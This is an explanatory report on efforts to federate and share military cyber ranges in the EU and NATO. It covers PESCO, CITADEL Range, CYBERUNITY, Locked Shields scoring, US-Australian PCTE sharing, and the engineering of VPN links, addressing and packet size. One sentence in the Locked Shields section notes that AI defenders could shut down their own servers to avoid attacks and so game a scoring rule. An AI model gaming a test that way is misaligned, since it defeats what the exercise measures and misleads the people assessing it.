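Switzerland applied to take part in October 2024, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, approved its participation on 20 May 2025. In armasuisse's *Increasing cyber defence* (2025), the Swiss government described the goal as linking national training infrastructures to make training realistic, ambitious and efficient. According to C4ISRNET's *Switzerland to expand EU defense ties with new cyber defense role* (2025), the remaining formalities were an invitation from Estonia and an administrative arrangement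 that the Swiss had to conclude.

The approval shows that a country outside both the EU and NATO can join the project, which would matter to other allied governments that wanted to use the same ranges. Joining is slow, however. Switzerland waited about seven months for the Council's decision alone, and that decision did not connect a Swiss range to anything.

### What the project has delivered

The deliverables entry in PESCO's 2024 leaflet on the project, *Cyber Ranges Federations (CRF)*, reads "No deliverables achieved yet". The project was then about three years old and had been due to enter its execution phase in 2023.

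The 2025 edition, PESCO's *Cyber Ranges Federation (CRF)*, lists four deliverables: an international community, knowledge sharing, contact with related projects and consortia, and support for joint applications to the European Defence Fund. None of these is a link, a technical standard or a shared service. The EDA's project, which involved many of the same countries, had already produced something close to the first two by 2021. The change from "none" to four is therefore weaker evidence of progress than it appears, and some of it may reflect a looser definition of a deliverable.

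The leaflet also may not be fully reliable. The 2024 edition places the project under cyber operations in the EU's list of military priorities, while the 2025 edition places it under "Ground Combat Capabilities". This looks like a copying mistake, which would suggest that the page wasn't checked carefully.

*Integration of the European Capability Process in Member States' Administration* (Lawrence, 2026) draws partly on interviews about Estonia's use of EU defence programmes. It reports that Estonian officials consider PESCO useful for coordination between governments, and see a particular advantage where a PESCO project can help win money from the European Defence Fund. An industrial consortium gets a 10 percent funding bonus for a link to a PESCO project. On this view, governments use PESCO to agree on what they need, and the building is funded and done elsewhere. The officials also said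 that a PESCO project's success depends heavily on how well it is led.

Some evidence supports this reading. Cordet lists one Defence Fund project, CITADEL Range, that has a link to the federation. An Estonian foundation coordinates the project. This is at least partial progress towards the third criterion. For the fourth, the 2025 leaflet mentions contact with related projects but does not name them.

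### Where things stood in late 2026

The 2025 leaflet gives 2026 as the completion year. In June 2026, PESCO's web page *Cyber Ranges Federations (CRF)* still did not mark the project "closed", the label used for finished and abandoned projects. Neither the leaflets nor the web page mentions a permanent link, a catalogue of connected ranges or a joint exercise.

The annual reviews do not provide the missing information. In September 2025, the PESCO Secretariat's *PESCO Projects' Progress Report* (2025) put the federation in a group of three cyber projects that had "evolved in efforts to evaluate, consolidate, and deploy cyber capabilities", which is too vague to show what any one of them had done. The Secretariat was much more specific about a coordination centre for cyber operations, which it said had reached initial operational capability, and about rapid response teams, which it said were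 regularly deploying to guard against intrusions. It also warned that some stalled projects might have to close, but did not name the federation among them.

A year later, the European Defence Agency's *More PESCO projects enter delivery phase, report shows* (2026) again singled out the response teams. It also reported that the coordination centre was becoming a permanent EU body and that a platform for sharing cyber threat information was moving towards procurement. It did not mention the federation of ranges. This omission is weak evidence on its own, because a short news item cannot cover all 74 projects. But the agency named cyber defence as one of the areas with particular impact that year, so a permanent network of military ranges would have been an obvious success to include.

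The EDA also observed that projects with its expert support tend to make stronger progress. According to both leaflets, the federation has no such support. But the agency was praising its own service, and better-run projects may be more likely to ask for help. Still, it is odd that the PESCO project has no formal support from the EDA, which spent years working on the same problem.

The federation is not unusual among PESCO projects. Cordet found that only three of the 83 projects launched since 2017 had achieved their objectives by the end of 2025. The Secretariat found that 52 of 66 ongoing projects reported some progress, but a project can progress every year without finishing, and the federation may well be an example.

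The other PESCO cyber projects have progressed faster, though their tasks were arguably easier. A country can send experts to a response team or officers to a coordination centre without letting anyone into its own networks. To join a permanent federation, it has to open part of a military facility to outsiders and keep it compatible with their ranges for years. The most concrete technical plan to come out of the Estonian-led effort is a Defence Fund project outside PESCO. According to KIOS's *CITADEL Range*, the project will add seven tools to existing ranges and connect them through a common protocol.

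## What are EU-funded projects building now?

CITADEL Range is the largest of a series of projects in which the EU has paid companies, universities and defence bodies to make separate ranges work together. Most are building catalogues, scenario languages, scoring tools and other software for existing ranges. A 2021 study had already described many of the problems they are trying to solve.

### What the four pilots found in 2021

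CONCORDIA, CyberSec4Europe, ECHO and SPARTA, four projects that tested how a European network of cybersecurity centres might work, set up a joint focus group on cyber ranges. CyberSec4Europe alone had 43 participants from 22 countries, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 3* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results. *The Current State of The Art and Future of European Cyber Range* (Virág, Čegan and colleagues, 2021) reports what the focus group learned.

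In 2019 the pilots had no agreed definition of a cyber range. Two years later the study used ECSO's definition, but still found no standard for what counts as a range or for the technical requirements of a federation. People still used the term for anything from a single laptop, ECSO's extreme example, to the Estonian defence ministry's facility, which cost millions of euros.

According to the study, content was a bigger limitation than equipment. A good training course can take weeks or months to create, and most large defence exercises take one to two years to develop and test. Range owners could avoid much of this work by exchanging scenarios, but a scenario written for one platform did not transfer easily to another. Two organisations that wanted to share had to use the same platform, so one often had to switch. A shared library would also need constant upkeep, because most attacks from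 five years earlier no longer worked.

Two of the pilots, CONCORDIA and ECHO, tried opposite remedies. CONCORDIA released KYPO, an open-source range platform from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. KYPO's scenarios are readable text files, so any organisation that runs the platform can load them. CONCORDIA reported that the platform had already been used in university courses and to train energy-sector professionals. ECHO let owners keep their own platforms and designed a marketplace where a customer could order services from several ranges through one intermediary.

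Virág and colleagues liked both ideas. They suggested one central open-source platform with a single library of scenarios, and a marketplace through which providers could distribute content. Two of the four authors worked for companies that could expect to sell through such a marketplace, and one of those companies, RHEA, had helped build ECHO's federation. This makes their forecast that a marketplace would solve the difficulties less reliable than their account of the difficulties themselves.

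### Three sources of money

The EU's research programmes, Horizon 2020 and its successor Horizon Europe, pay mainly for new ideas and prototypes. One result is FORESIGHT, the cross-sector training project that almost 100 experts evaluated. By March 2023 it had joined three ranges and six smaller training environments, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, and had produced courses for aviation, shipping and power grids. CORDIS still describes the platform as a prototype, which is a reasonable result for a research grant, but keeping it running requires money from another source.

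The Digital Europe Programme pays to put digital technology into use. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC), the permanent body for which the four pilots were a trial, manages the programme's cybersecurity calls. A call document from the ECCC (2025), for example, includes coordinated preparedness testing, which is more a service than a research topic. CYBERUNITY won its funding in a 2022 call that explicitly mentioned cyber ranges.

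The European Defence Fund has €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to Defence Industry Europe's *European Commission allocates €1.07 billion to 57 defence projects*. In the 2024 round, the Fund covered all or nearly all the cost of the research projects, but a smaller share of many development projects. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.9.2025* (2025) puts the cost of CITADEL Range, a development project, at €60.4 million and the EU's grant at no more than €48 million. About €12 million therefore has to come from elsewhere, although several partners have announced "€60 million from the Fund".

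The table lists the main projects. The costs of FACT and FEDERATES come from the European Commission's factsheets, *FACT* (2023) and *FEDERATES* (2023). The cost of ACTING comes from the Bulgarian Defence Institute, and that of CYBERWISER.eu, an early training project, comes from CORDIS.

| Project | Source of money | Dates | Total cost (EU share) | Coordinator | Promised output | Reported output |
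|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYBERWISER.eu | Horizon 2020 | Sept 2018 – Feb 2021 | €5.3m (€4.1m) | Atos Spain | Training platform | Platform design, scenarios, pilots |
| Open Cyber Range | Norway Grants | March 2021 – Feb 2024 | €2.5m (none) | Estonian defence ministry | Range open to companies | Completed platform |
| ACTING | Defence Fund | Dec 2022 – Dec 2026 | €17.8m (–) | Bulgarian Defence Institute | Network of linked specialist ranges | Coordination platform, in development in May 2026 |
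| CYBERUNITY | Digital Europe | Sept 2023 – Aug 2026 | – | NTNU, Norway | Open specifications, ranges on demand | Public event with two ranges |
| FACT | Defence Fund | 36 months, kick-off Jan 2024 | €29.7m (€26.9m) | Kongsberg, Norway | Federated range for testing equipment | System design, early demonstration |
| FEDERATES | Defence Fund | 36 months | €35.2m (€29.6m) | Rheinmetall, Germany | Shared military simulations | – |
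| CITADEL Range | Defence Fund | Nov 2025 – April 2029 | €60.4m (€48m) | CR14, Estonia | Seven additions to existing ranges | – |

Most of this funding now goes to defence projects. ACTING, FACT and CITADEL Range together cost about €108 million, roughly twenty times as much as CYBERWISER.eu. They can therefore afford work that a civilian research team could not, such as handling classified data, but their results may be harder for civilian agencies to use.

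### CYBERUNITY and its open specifications

CYBERUNITY is the main civilian attempt to give ranges with different owners a common set of rules. According to *Community for Integrating and Opening Cyber Range Infrastructures*, from AIT, an Austrian research institute and project partner, the project planned to join the partners' ranges and then "open" the specifications to everyone else. An interoperability specification might state, for example, how one range requests a service from another and what format the results take. If the specification is open, the owner of an outside range can build to it without joining the consortium or buying a partner's product. This avoids the choice described in the 2021 study between using the same platform and not sharing at all.

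The project also planned to offer "Cyber-Range-as­-a-Service", an idea from cloud computing in which a customer orders a range for the length of an exercise instead of owning one. AIT expected about 2,000 defenders to benefit, including people in regions without a range of their own. The other promised products were a knowledge repository and several cross-border scenarios involving critical sectors.

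The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) coordinated the ten-member consortium, which included five Greek members and CR14, the Estonian foundation that now leads CITADEL Range. A project of this size can agree on rules more quickly than a group of ministries, but it has less power to make others follow them.

CYNET's *CYBERUNITY* describes the practical work in more detail. CYNET, the Cypriot research network, led the testing and the search for users. It also worked on common reporting of exercises and on a certificate showing that different ranges can operate together. The certificate could be the project's most useful product for anyone comparing ranges. ECSO's form only records what a provider says its range can do, whereas a proper certification test would require two ranges to exchange something. Passing that test would not show that the two ranges are equally difficult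 for an attacker.

There are few published results. GÉANT's *Community for Integrating and Opening Cyber Range Infrastructures*, a five-minute conference talk in April 2024, set out the plan. In October the project invited the public to an interactive exercise and live demonstrations of the NTNU and AIT ranges. The invitation, CYNET-CSIRT's *CYBERUNITY Demonstration*, does not mention a link between the two ranges. The funding period ended in August 2026, but AIT and CYNET still describe the results in the future tense. Neither description names a certified range or gives the number of defenders who took part.

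Researchers at NTNU have also proposed an ontology, a formal vocabulary that software can search, for describing cyber ranges (Kampourakis, Takaronis and colleagues, 2026, *An Ontology-Based Framework for Cyber Range Representation*). If two owners described their ranges in it, a program could search both descriptions at once for a suitable range.

### CITADEL Range

The European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2024* lists €48 million from the European Defence Fund for a "Next-Generation Cooperative Cyber Range", and the whole amount went to CITADEL Range. The Commission avoided paying rival consortia to build competing systems, but it also made the topic dependent on one very large group. Most partners count 39 organisations from 18 member states, while KIOS CoE, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, counts 36 from 19. The group includes arms manufacturers such as Airbus,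 Leonardo and Thales, as well as universities, range companies and the Romanian defence ministry.

Despite its name, the project will produce components for existing ranges, not a new range. Nortal's *European Consortium Secures €60M to Advance Cyber Defence*, an announcement by an Estonian partner, lists seven areas of work:

- **Classified information.** Countries could hold secret exercises together by protecting each piece of data, wherever it goes, instead of relying only on a secure network around it.
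- **Cyber operations.** Forces could rehearse an operation from beginning to end.
- **Multi-domain operations.** A cyberattack in the exercise could affect a simulated operation on land, at sea, in the air or in space.
- **Artificial intelligence.** AI would make exercises more realistic and reduce the work of preparing and running them.
- **Digital twins.** These are detailed virtual copies of particular systems, for example a ship's control network.
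- **Accreditation.** EU-wide rules would state what a range has to be able to do and what a trainee has to have learned.
- **Pooling and sharing.** A common system would let countries use one another's ranges.

The results will share a domain-specific language as well as the common protocol, according to *Cyber Infrastructure for Training in Advanced Defence Exercises and Learning*, from the Royal Military Academy, a Belgian partner. A protocol governs how programs exchange messages, while a domain-specific language gives them a shared way to express a particular subject, here presumably the contents of an exercise. Ranges need both because they cannot use messages they receive but cannot interpret.

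Each component will also work by itself, which makes the project easier to adopt. A ministry could take only the digital twins, for example, but this would improve its national range without bringing it any closer to sharing that range. Accreditation and pooling, the two areas that matter most for federation, benefit a country the least if it acts alone.

CybExer (2026), the Estonian company that leads the AI work, divides it into six parts: a general framework, content creation, a red team, a blue team, a moderator, and analytics and reporting. The company argues for using AI because scenarios take people a long time to write by hand, and a team that has seen one knows what is coming. An AI red team could vary its attack each time. The AI work will also supply performance measurements to the accreditation work.

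CybExer's chief operating officer, Aare Reintam, said the exercises would let forces test "AI-enabled capabilities" before depending on them. This is the closest any of the projects' descriptions comes to treating a European range as a place to measure AI. But Reintam meant tools that armed forces might adopt, and the published plan includes no common test of how well an AI agent can break into a network.

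The timetable is a problem for the AI work in particular. Applications for the 2024 round closed on 5 November 2024. The project began a year later and runs until 30 April 2029, so its last results will come about four and a half years after the proposal. Accreditation rules can remain useful over that period, but a plan for an AI attacker will need frequent revision. If the partners design the framework so that it doesn't depend on a particular model, they could replace the model and keep the rest.

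### Simulators, equipment tests and an Estonian-Norwegian range

FEDERATES connects military simulations rather than cyber ranges. The European Commission describes it as a service for "distributed synthetic training", in which units at different sites take part in the same simulated operation. Its 32 organisations plan to reuse simulators that member states already own and to create a marketplace for simulation services. The project's factsheet does not mention cyberattacks.

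The link to cyber ranges would be CITADEL Range's work on multi-domain operations. For example, if an intruder on a range disabled a radar station, the simulator would have to hide approaching aircraft from the station's operators. At least seven organisations belong to both consortia, including Rheinmetall Electronics, which leads FEDERATES. So the two groups have people who could design such a connection, although neither the factsheet nor Nortal's announcement describes one.

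FACT is closer to intrusion testing, because its purpose is to find weaknesses in military equipment instead of training people. It is a "cyber-physical" range, which covers equipment whose software controls something physical. The partners want a common toolbox and architecture for these tests. LMT, a Latvian partner, reports in *FACT advancement demonstrated during its third End User Conference* (2025) that by the end of April 2025 the partners had completed the system design and shown an early version to representatives of eight defence ministries. The demonstration covered the architecture and a knowledge base. LMT does not report a test of any equipment.

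The Open Cyber Range was a smaller project by Estonia and Norway, funded by a Norwegian grant scheme, not the EU budget. Its planned budget was €3.3 million, according to NTNU's *Open Cyber Range*, and its final cost was €2.5 million, according to EEA Grants' *Open Cyber Range (OCR)*. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Open Cyber Range* says the platform differs from other national ranges because private companies can use it to hold exercises, build digital twins and test products. CR14 and NTNU, which built it with the ministry and Tallinn University of Technology, later worked together in CYBERUNITY and FACT.

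### Do the projects build on one another?

Many of the same people move from one project to the next. A laboratory at Belgium's Royal Military Academy worked on ECHO, then ACTING and now CITADEL Range, as Cylab's *Military Cloud* shows. The paper *ACTING* (Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues, 2026) has authors from nine organisations, six of which are also in CITADEL Range. CR14 has taken part in at least four of the projects in the table. Engineers can therefore use what they learned from one federation, whether it worked or failed, when they build the next.

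The European Commission's *Next Generation Cooperative Cyber Range Capability* (2024), the text behind the CITADEL Range call, refers to earlier investments by the Defence Fund and Horizon Europe. According to FASI, a funding-information site that reproduces the call, those investments had already produced mature but separate components for visualisation, scoring, scenarios and federation. On this reading, the purpose of CITADEL Range is to combine them.

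There is also some evidence of technical reuse. Christou and colleagues say that ACTING builds on ECHO's federation. KYPO has continued beyond CONCORDIA: Masaryk University lists CITADEL Range among its current projects, and in November 2025 Cylab ran an exercise to test how much load KYPO could handle. That test does not mean Cylab has adopted KYPO, and adopting the platform can take a lot of work. AERAS (2025), another EU-funded project that chose KYPO, reported that the platform needed "deep adaptations" before it met the project's requirements.

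The evidence that these projects duplicate each other is strongest where they promise the same product. The EDA began work on an exercise language in its second phase, ACTING has written one, and CITADEL Range plans a common language too. ECHO designed a marketplace for range services, ACTING has a service catalogue, CYBERUNITY promised ranges on demand, and CITADEL Range will have a pooling system. These may be successive versions of one design, but the partners have published little that would show this, such as a statement that CITADEL Range will accept exercises written in ACTING's language.

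Duplicating a marketplace can do more damage than duplicating a scoring tool, which wastes some money. Virág and colleagues pointed out that a marketplace becomes more valuable to everyone as more customers join, and Christou and colleagues admit that ACTING's value depends on providers actually publishing their services. So four half-empty catalogues would be worth much less than one full one. Some separation is still justified, because a defence ministry cannot advertise a classified range in a catalogue open to everyone.

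The projects' schedules make it harder for them to build on one another. Nortal writes that CITADEL Range's results will support ACTING and FACT and connect with CYBERUNITY. But CYBERUNITY ended in August 2026, ACTING is due to end this month, and FACT's 36 months are almost over, while CITADEL Range has more than two years to go. CITADEL Range can still adopt the other projects' specifications and software if their partners publish them in a usable form and somebody maintains them until then.

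## How do NATO and other allies share ranges?

NATO members and their partners usually train on one host's range, which avoids the need to make separate ranges work together. The EU projects are still building tools for that. In 2026, more than 4,000 defenders from 41 countries took part in the Locked Shields exercise, according to *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research and training centre in Estonia. The teams connected from their own countries. The EDA's term for this is sharing, because many countries use the host's range without linking their own ranges to it.

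### Estonia's range for NATO

NATO's main range host is the Estonian foundation CR14, which grew out of a range that the Estonian armed forces set up in 2011 or 2012. Estonia proposed this range to NATO as a training ground in 2013, according to ERR News' *Estonia Hopes to House NATO's Cyber Training Ground*. CR14 says the Estonian infrastructure has been the basis of the NATO Cyber Range since the alliance's 2014 summit in Wales. NATO therefore found a host within about a year of the proposal, whereas the EDA needed seven years to demonstrate a temporary link.

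The Estonian Ministry of Defence (2019) opened new premises for the range in April 2019. By then, more than 5,000 people from over 30 countries had taken part in exercises on it. Estonia's range capabilities had cost more than €10 million to develop, according to *Cyber Estonia*, written for the US military's European Command (Hall, 2019). The Estonian government pays part of CR14's costs, and NATO members and partner countries contribute under memoranda of understanding.

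CR14 separates its ranges by user. The national range serves Estonia and its bilateral partners and hosts Locked Shields, while the NATO range hosts the alliance's own exercises. Companies use the Open Cyber Range, and CR14 also has a classified range. According to Fiorenza, in *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025*, CR14 is the only cyber centre with NATO accreditation, up to NATO Secret.

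Estonia makes important decisions about the NATO Cyber Range. For example, its defence procurement agency hired two companies to develop the software used to prepare and run exercises on it, as Shephard Media's *Estonia to develop command platform for NATO Cyber Range* reports.

Allies also use CR14 for much smaller events, which are the simplest form of sharing. In May 2026, US soldiers travelled to Tallinn and spent five days defending simulated power and rail networks against an Estonian red team, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Sword 26* (2026).

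### Two exercises with remote teams

Cyber Coalition, NATO's annual cyber defence exercise, had 1,300 participants from 29 allies and seven partner countries in 2025, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Cyber Coalition 2025* (2025). Only about 200 of them went to Tallinn. The others worked from military headquarters and other sites around the world, using virtual systems hosted by CR14, according to The Record's *Amid rising threats, NATO holds its largest-ever cyberdefense exercise*. During the pandemic in 2020, even the people who control the exercise worked from different countries, according to Cowan's *Cyber Coalition 2020* (2020).

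Teams from several countries can join the same scenario by logging in to one range remotely, so shared scenarios alone do not require linking ranges. A live link is needed when part of the target network exists only on another range.

Cyber Coalition is not much use for comparing teams, because each team's result depends on what the others tell it. Its director, Brian Caplan, said the storylines require countries to share information and that no country can succeed alone.

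Locked Shields is closer to a measurement. Each blue team defends its own copy of the same network. The teams have one day to learn the network and then face two days of attacks. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022), a study by people who had helped run the exercise, explains the scoring. Software regularly checks whether each team's services are available. Human "users" then try to work with them, because a team could otherwise build a dummy service that passes the software checks but is useless to people.

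In 2022, the organisers gave equal weight to keeping services running and resisting attacks, so teams would gain nothing by taking their systems offline. A similar rule would suit tests with AI defenders, which can also shut down their own servers. The organisers can also compensate a team that loses points because of a fault in the host's infrastructure.

Even so, the scores are only roughly comparable, because some red-team members are more experienced and can carry out more sophisticated attacks. The organisers hold workshops beforehand to reduce the difference, but admit that they cannot treat every team equally. Teams with similar total scores can also have different strengths. Three teams in the study finished with similar scores, but two had done better at keeping services running and the third at stopping attacks.

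Comparing results between years is even harder, because the organisers redesigned the scoring in 2025 to reward collaboration and resilience, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace*. The ranking is also of teams, which can combine countries. LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* reports that a joint team from Latvia and Singapore won in 2026, and its score doesn't show how either country would have done alone.

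### The American platform and its allied users

The largest published agreement between allies on a range platform is between the United States and Australia. It covers the Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE), an online platform where military teams build simulated networks and train. The US Army develops PCTE, and US Cyber Command is its main user.

The agreement took effect on 3 November 2020 and was worth $215.19 million over six years, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *US and Australia sign first-ever cyber agreement to develop virtual training range* (2020), which does not give each country's share of the cost. The two countries agreed to develop training content and tactics together on PCTE, as U.S. Cyber Command's *CTC PA signed with Australia* explains, and Australian feedback was to shape the platform. Australia would therefore help to improve the range as well as use it,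 but this is still sharing, since there is no second range to connect.

The main benefit of sharing is that forces can reuse one another's work. Before the Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE), US and allied forces built a range for each event, which could take months. Forces that use the same platform also avoid having to move scenarios between platforms, which European range owners find difficult.

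There is good evidence that Australia got a working system. Its forces use PCTE as their primary platform for cyber training. In 2024 they hosted an exercise on it from Canberra, with 77 Australians and 100 people from the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand), according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Five Eyes team up on cyber training platform* (2024). In May 2025, US Cyber Command staff ran technical workshops in Australia where operators built simulated networks, including one for attacks on maritime systems. It is less clear how much of PCTE's content or software has come from Australia.

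The agreement's six-year term ended in November 2026. An Australian officer said in 2025 that the armed forces were working to expand their access (Australian Department of Defence, 2025), so the two countries may well have planned to continue.

New Zealand gets its access through Australia. Under a memorandum the two countries signed in March 2026, Australia reserves part of its PCTE resources for New Zealand, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). The memorandum covers the unclassified version of the platform and sets rules for security and administration. The New Zealand Defence Force also expects technical support and more capacity to create and share training content. Neither announcement gives a price. New Zealand avoids the cost of developing a platform, but it now depends on the United States to develop PCTE and on Australia to share it.

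Estonia and Norway chose a different arrangement for the Open Cyber Range, the clearest Nordic-Baltic example. According to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Cyber security*, the software is open source, so anyone can use it without buying a licence, and customers can design their own exercises in its scenario language. An ally could therefore log in to the Estonian installation or run its own copy. Running its own copy would make the ally less dependent on Estonia, but the two countries would have to keep their versions compatible to continue exchanging scenarios.

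### Do allies test whether their ranges work together?

The United States connects separate test ranges through the Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC). The U.S. Department of Defense describes it as a permanent nationwide capability for testing equipment across several sites, including cyber tests. JMETC took in the National Cyber Range after a reorganisation in October 2012. More than a decade later, the programme was still extending its network, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The network connects ranges within one country's defence department, and it is unclear whether allies can use it.

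At CWIX, NATO's annual interoperability event, engineers connect national systems and find out what fails. In 2026, more than 4,000 participants from 46 countries met in Poland for three weeks and ran over 30,000 tests, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), which organises the event. Participants check whether data arrives and whether the receiving country can understand and use it.

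CWIX appears to use the NATO Cyber Range as infrastructure for testing other systems, rather than testing cyber ranges themselves. The UK Ministry of Defence's *CWIX 2026* (2026) describes the systems under test as command-and-control systems and IT services, some experimental and others almost ready for operations. Cyber is one of the 19 subject areas, and CR14 lists CWIX among the events that the NATO Cyber Range supports. The results do not show whether, say, a Finnish range could load an Italian scenario. The same method would suit that question well, though, with each country trying to run the others' scenarios and recording what broke.

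### How countries divide their effort between NATO and the EU

NATO had only a small part in the European Defence Agency (EDA)'s federation project. It observed the first stage, and in 2018 the EDA said the next stage would look for ways to coordinate with NATO's own capabilities. None of the three sub-projects the EDA described in 2021 was a connection to the NATO range.

Countries in both NATO and the EU have no published division of labour between the two, but they generally use NATO's range for large regular exercises and EU programmes to pay for common tools. Estonia is central to both efforts, since it hosts the NATO range, coordinates the PESCO project and leads CITADEL Range through CR14. This should make it easier to reuse the results of one effort in the other, but it also makes both depend to some extent on the same specialists in a small country.

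The pattern has exceptions, and NATO has also helped to increase the number of separate platforms. Luxembourg, a member of the PESCO federation, worked with NATO's procurement agency to acquire a range of its own. The agency gave CybExer a three-year contract to develop it, according to ERR News' *Estonian cyber security company to develop 'cyber range' for Luxembourg*.

The two groups of countries also take part in the same exercises. Austria, Ireland and Switzerland are outside NATO but joined Cyber Coalition 2025 as partners, as did the EU. The EU's military staff also joined CWIX in 2025, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2025).

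### One platform or many

A common platform is probably cheaper for most users, because the host builds and maintains it once. The €10 million spent in Estonia by 2019 supported exercises for more than 30 countries. CITADEL Range will cost about six times as much, and its members must still maintain their own ranges. But the two figures cover different costs, and the Estonian one is old. The $215 million agreement on PCTE shows that a common platform can also be expensive.

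Users give up some control in return for this saving. A host can decide when to change the software and who gets time on the range, and it may hold detailed records of how well each country's defenders performed. A written guarantee like New Zealand's helps with access, but not with software changes or records. In a federation, each owner keeps its equipment and can keep its most sensitive records at home, but it has to maintain common interfaces and agree on changes with the other owners.

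Dependence on the host is the most serious weakness of the allied model. If the host withdraws or the platform fails, every user loses access at once. Australia seems aware of this, since it wants more access to PCTE but also has a long-term goal of developing a "sovereign cyber capability". The host may also depend on a supplier. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported that it ran more than half of the virtual machines in Locked Shields 2026, with no downtime. A federation is safer in this respect because its members can still train on their own ranges if one range drops out, although an exercise that needs the missing range would fail.

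A federation should also offer a greater variety of networks than a single host, although a good host can bring in some of that variety. More than 100 companies and other partners, including Siemens and Ericsson, contributed to Locked Shields 2026, so the exercise does not rely only on Estonian expertise. But a host can only bring in equipment and software that the owner is willing to hand over, not a classified system or a physical installation that is too large to move.

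Results are easier to compare when all teams use one platform, because the host can give them the same network, software and scoring rules. But the results apply to that network, and a team that defends it well may do badly on another. Governments that want to test performance on several countries' networks need either copies of those networks on one host's range or a way to use the original ranges together.

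## How are separate ranges connected and booked as one?

To use two countries' ranges together, the owners need a network link and a way to reserve both for the same dates. The link is the easier part. In 2017 an Estonian engineer joined parts of two national ranges with standard software, and most of the remaining work is agreeing on addresses, access and isolation. ECHO and ACTING have built booking software, but there is little sign so far that customers use it.

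### The tunnel

The most basic way to link two ranges is to have a router on one send its traffic over the internet to a router on the other. Snellings (2023), in *Automation of Cyber Range Federation Using KYPO CRP*, rejects this option because anyone listening on the connection could read the traffic. In a military exercise, that traffic would reveal how the attackers work and what the defenders miss.

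Range owners therefore use a virtual private network (VPN). A gateway at the edge of one range encrypts each data packet and puts it inside an ordinary internet packet. The gateway at the other range unwraps it, decrypts it and passes it to the right machine. Engineers call this path a tunnel, because nobody on the networks in between can read the contents. Interconnection requires a site-to-site VPN, which joins two whole networks. Someone who logs in remotely to one range needs only a host-to-site VPN, which connects a single computer.

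The choice of VPN software depends partly on the routers that traffic passes through. Many sites use network address translation (NAT), in which a router replaces internal addresses with its own before traffic leaves. Vallaots (2017), in *Federation of Cyber Ranges*, warns that IPsec, a common family of VPN protocols, may not work consistently behind NAT. Snellings chose OpenVPN, an open-source alternative, because it works well with NAT and is easy to install.

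With three or more ranges, the owners also have to decide which ones to connect directly. In a full mesh, every pair has its own tunnel, so N ranges need N(N − 1)/2 tunnels, which is three for three ranges but 45 for ten. Alternatively, each range can have one tunnel to a central gateway. This is simpler for each owner, but somebody has to run the gateway, and all the ranges lose contact with each other if it fails. Vallaots prefers a mesh, and Snellings built one, because the other ranges can carry on if one drops out. A mesh is probably right for a handful of national ranges, but maintaining the tunnels would take a lot of work in a federation of dozens.

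### One local network or two

The owners of two ranges can connect them at layer 2 or layer 3 of the network. A layer 2 connection extends a single local network across both ranges, so machines reach one another directly by hardware address. A layer 3 connection keeps two separate networks, and routers forward packets between them by IP address.

Whether ranges are joined by an extended local network or a routed link affects which attacks are possible. On a local network, a machine finds another by broadcasting a request to all of them, and an intruder can send a false reply and intercept the traffic that follows. This works across an extended local network but not across a routed link, because routers don't normally forward such broadcasts. The same machines may therefore be easier to break into over an extended local network.

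Routed links are more common than layer 2 links because they are cheaper. The Estonian-Czech test, ECHO and Snellings all used them. A layer 2 link through a telecoms provider needs the provider's cooperation and often new equipment. According to Vallaots, it also needs a single architect to decide addressing and isolation for all the ranges.

VXLAN is a compromise that wraps local network traffic inside IP packets, so that a local network can span a routed link. It also allows up to 16 million separate networks, compared with about 4,000 for ordinary virtual local networks, which helps when every team in a large exercise needs several. Vallaots did not test VXLAN and left it for later work.

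### Addresses

Most internal networks use a few blocks of private IP addresses that anyone may reuse, so two ranges can easily have the same addresses. If both have a server at 192.168.20.5, a machine that tries to reach the remote server will reach the local one instead. Snellings ran into this problem within a single copy of KYPO, the Czech open-source platform, which gives every group of training networks an internal network with the same addresses. A router trying to reach its counterpart in another group therefore searches its own network and never sends the packet out.

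The owners can avoid such clashes with a common numbering plan. Vallaots suggests addresses that start with 10, followed by a number for the country and one for the network, so that engineers can tell from an address where a machine is. *Open-VERSO* (2023), which deals with federated 5G test sites, recommends dividing one block of private addresses fairly among the sites and avoiding blocks that their other systems already use. It also advises each site to keep a live diagram of its network and a list of every machine. A central body has to maintain the plan and therefore knows where everything in the federation is, which some defence ministries may not like.

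A numbering plan also makes it harder to run identical tests. Snellings points out that linked copies of KYPO cannot all load the same scenario unchanged, because each copy needs its own addresses. Governments that wanted identical targets in several countries would have to leave the copies unlinked or renumber each one. Renumbering should not make a target harder to attack, but it would break any attack script or scoring tool that uses a fixed address.

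### Packet size

Ethernet usually carries at most 1,500 bytes per packet, and a tunnel uses some of that space. The simplest kind of tunnel, IPIP, puts one IP packet inside another. *Overlay and Virtual Private Networks Security Performances Analysis* describes its overhead as minimal. The extra header takes 20 bytes, leaving 1,480 for the original packet. VXLAN takes about 50 bytes, and encryption adds more.

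If a machine keeps sending packets of 1,500 bytes, the gateway has to split them or throw them away. Short messages such as a login can then get through while a large file transfer hangs. In an intrusion test, an observer might mistake the hang for a successful defence or a weak attacker. Engineers can prevent this by lowering the maximum packet size on both ranges before the test and sending a large file through the tunnel to check.

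The type of tunnel can also limit what the scenario contains. IPIP tunnels do not carry multicast traffic, in which one machine sends the same message to many others at once, so a scenario that depends on multicast needs a different type of tunnel.

### Access and isolation

A linked range has users its owner doesn't know. The owners can keep one central list of accounts, or each can keep its own list and accept the others' users. *Federated Cyber Range challenges* (Nicodème, 2020), an earlier Belgian thesis, lists this choice among the problems of federation and leaves identity management for future work.

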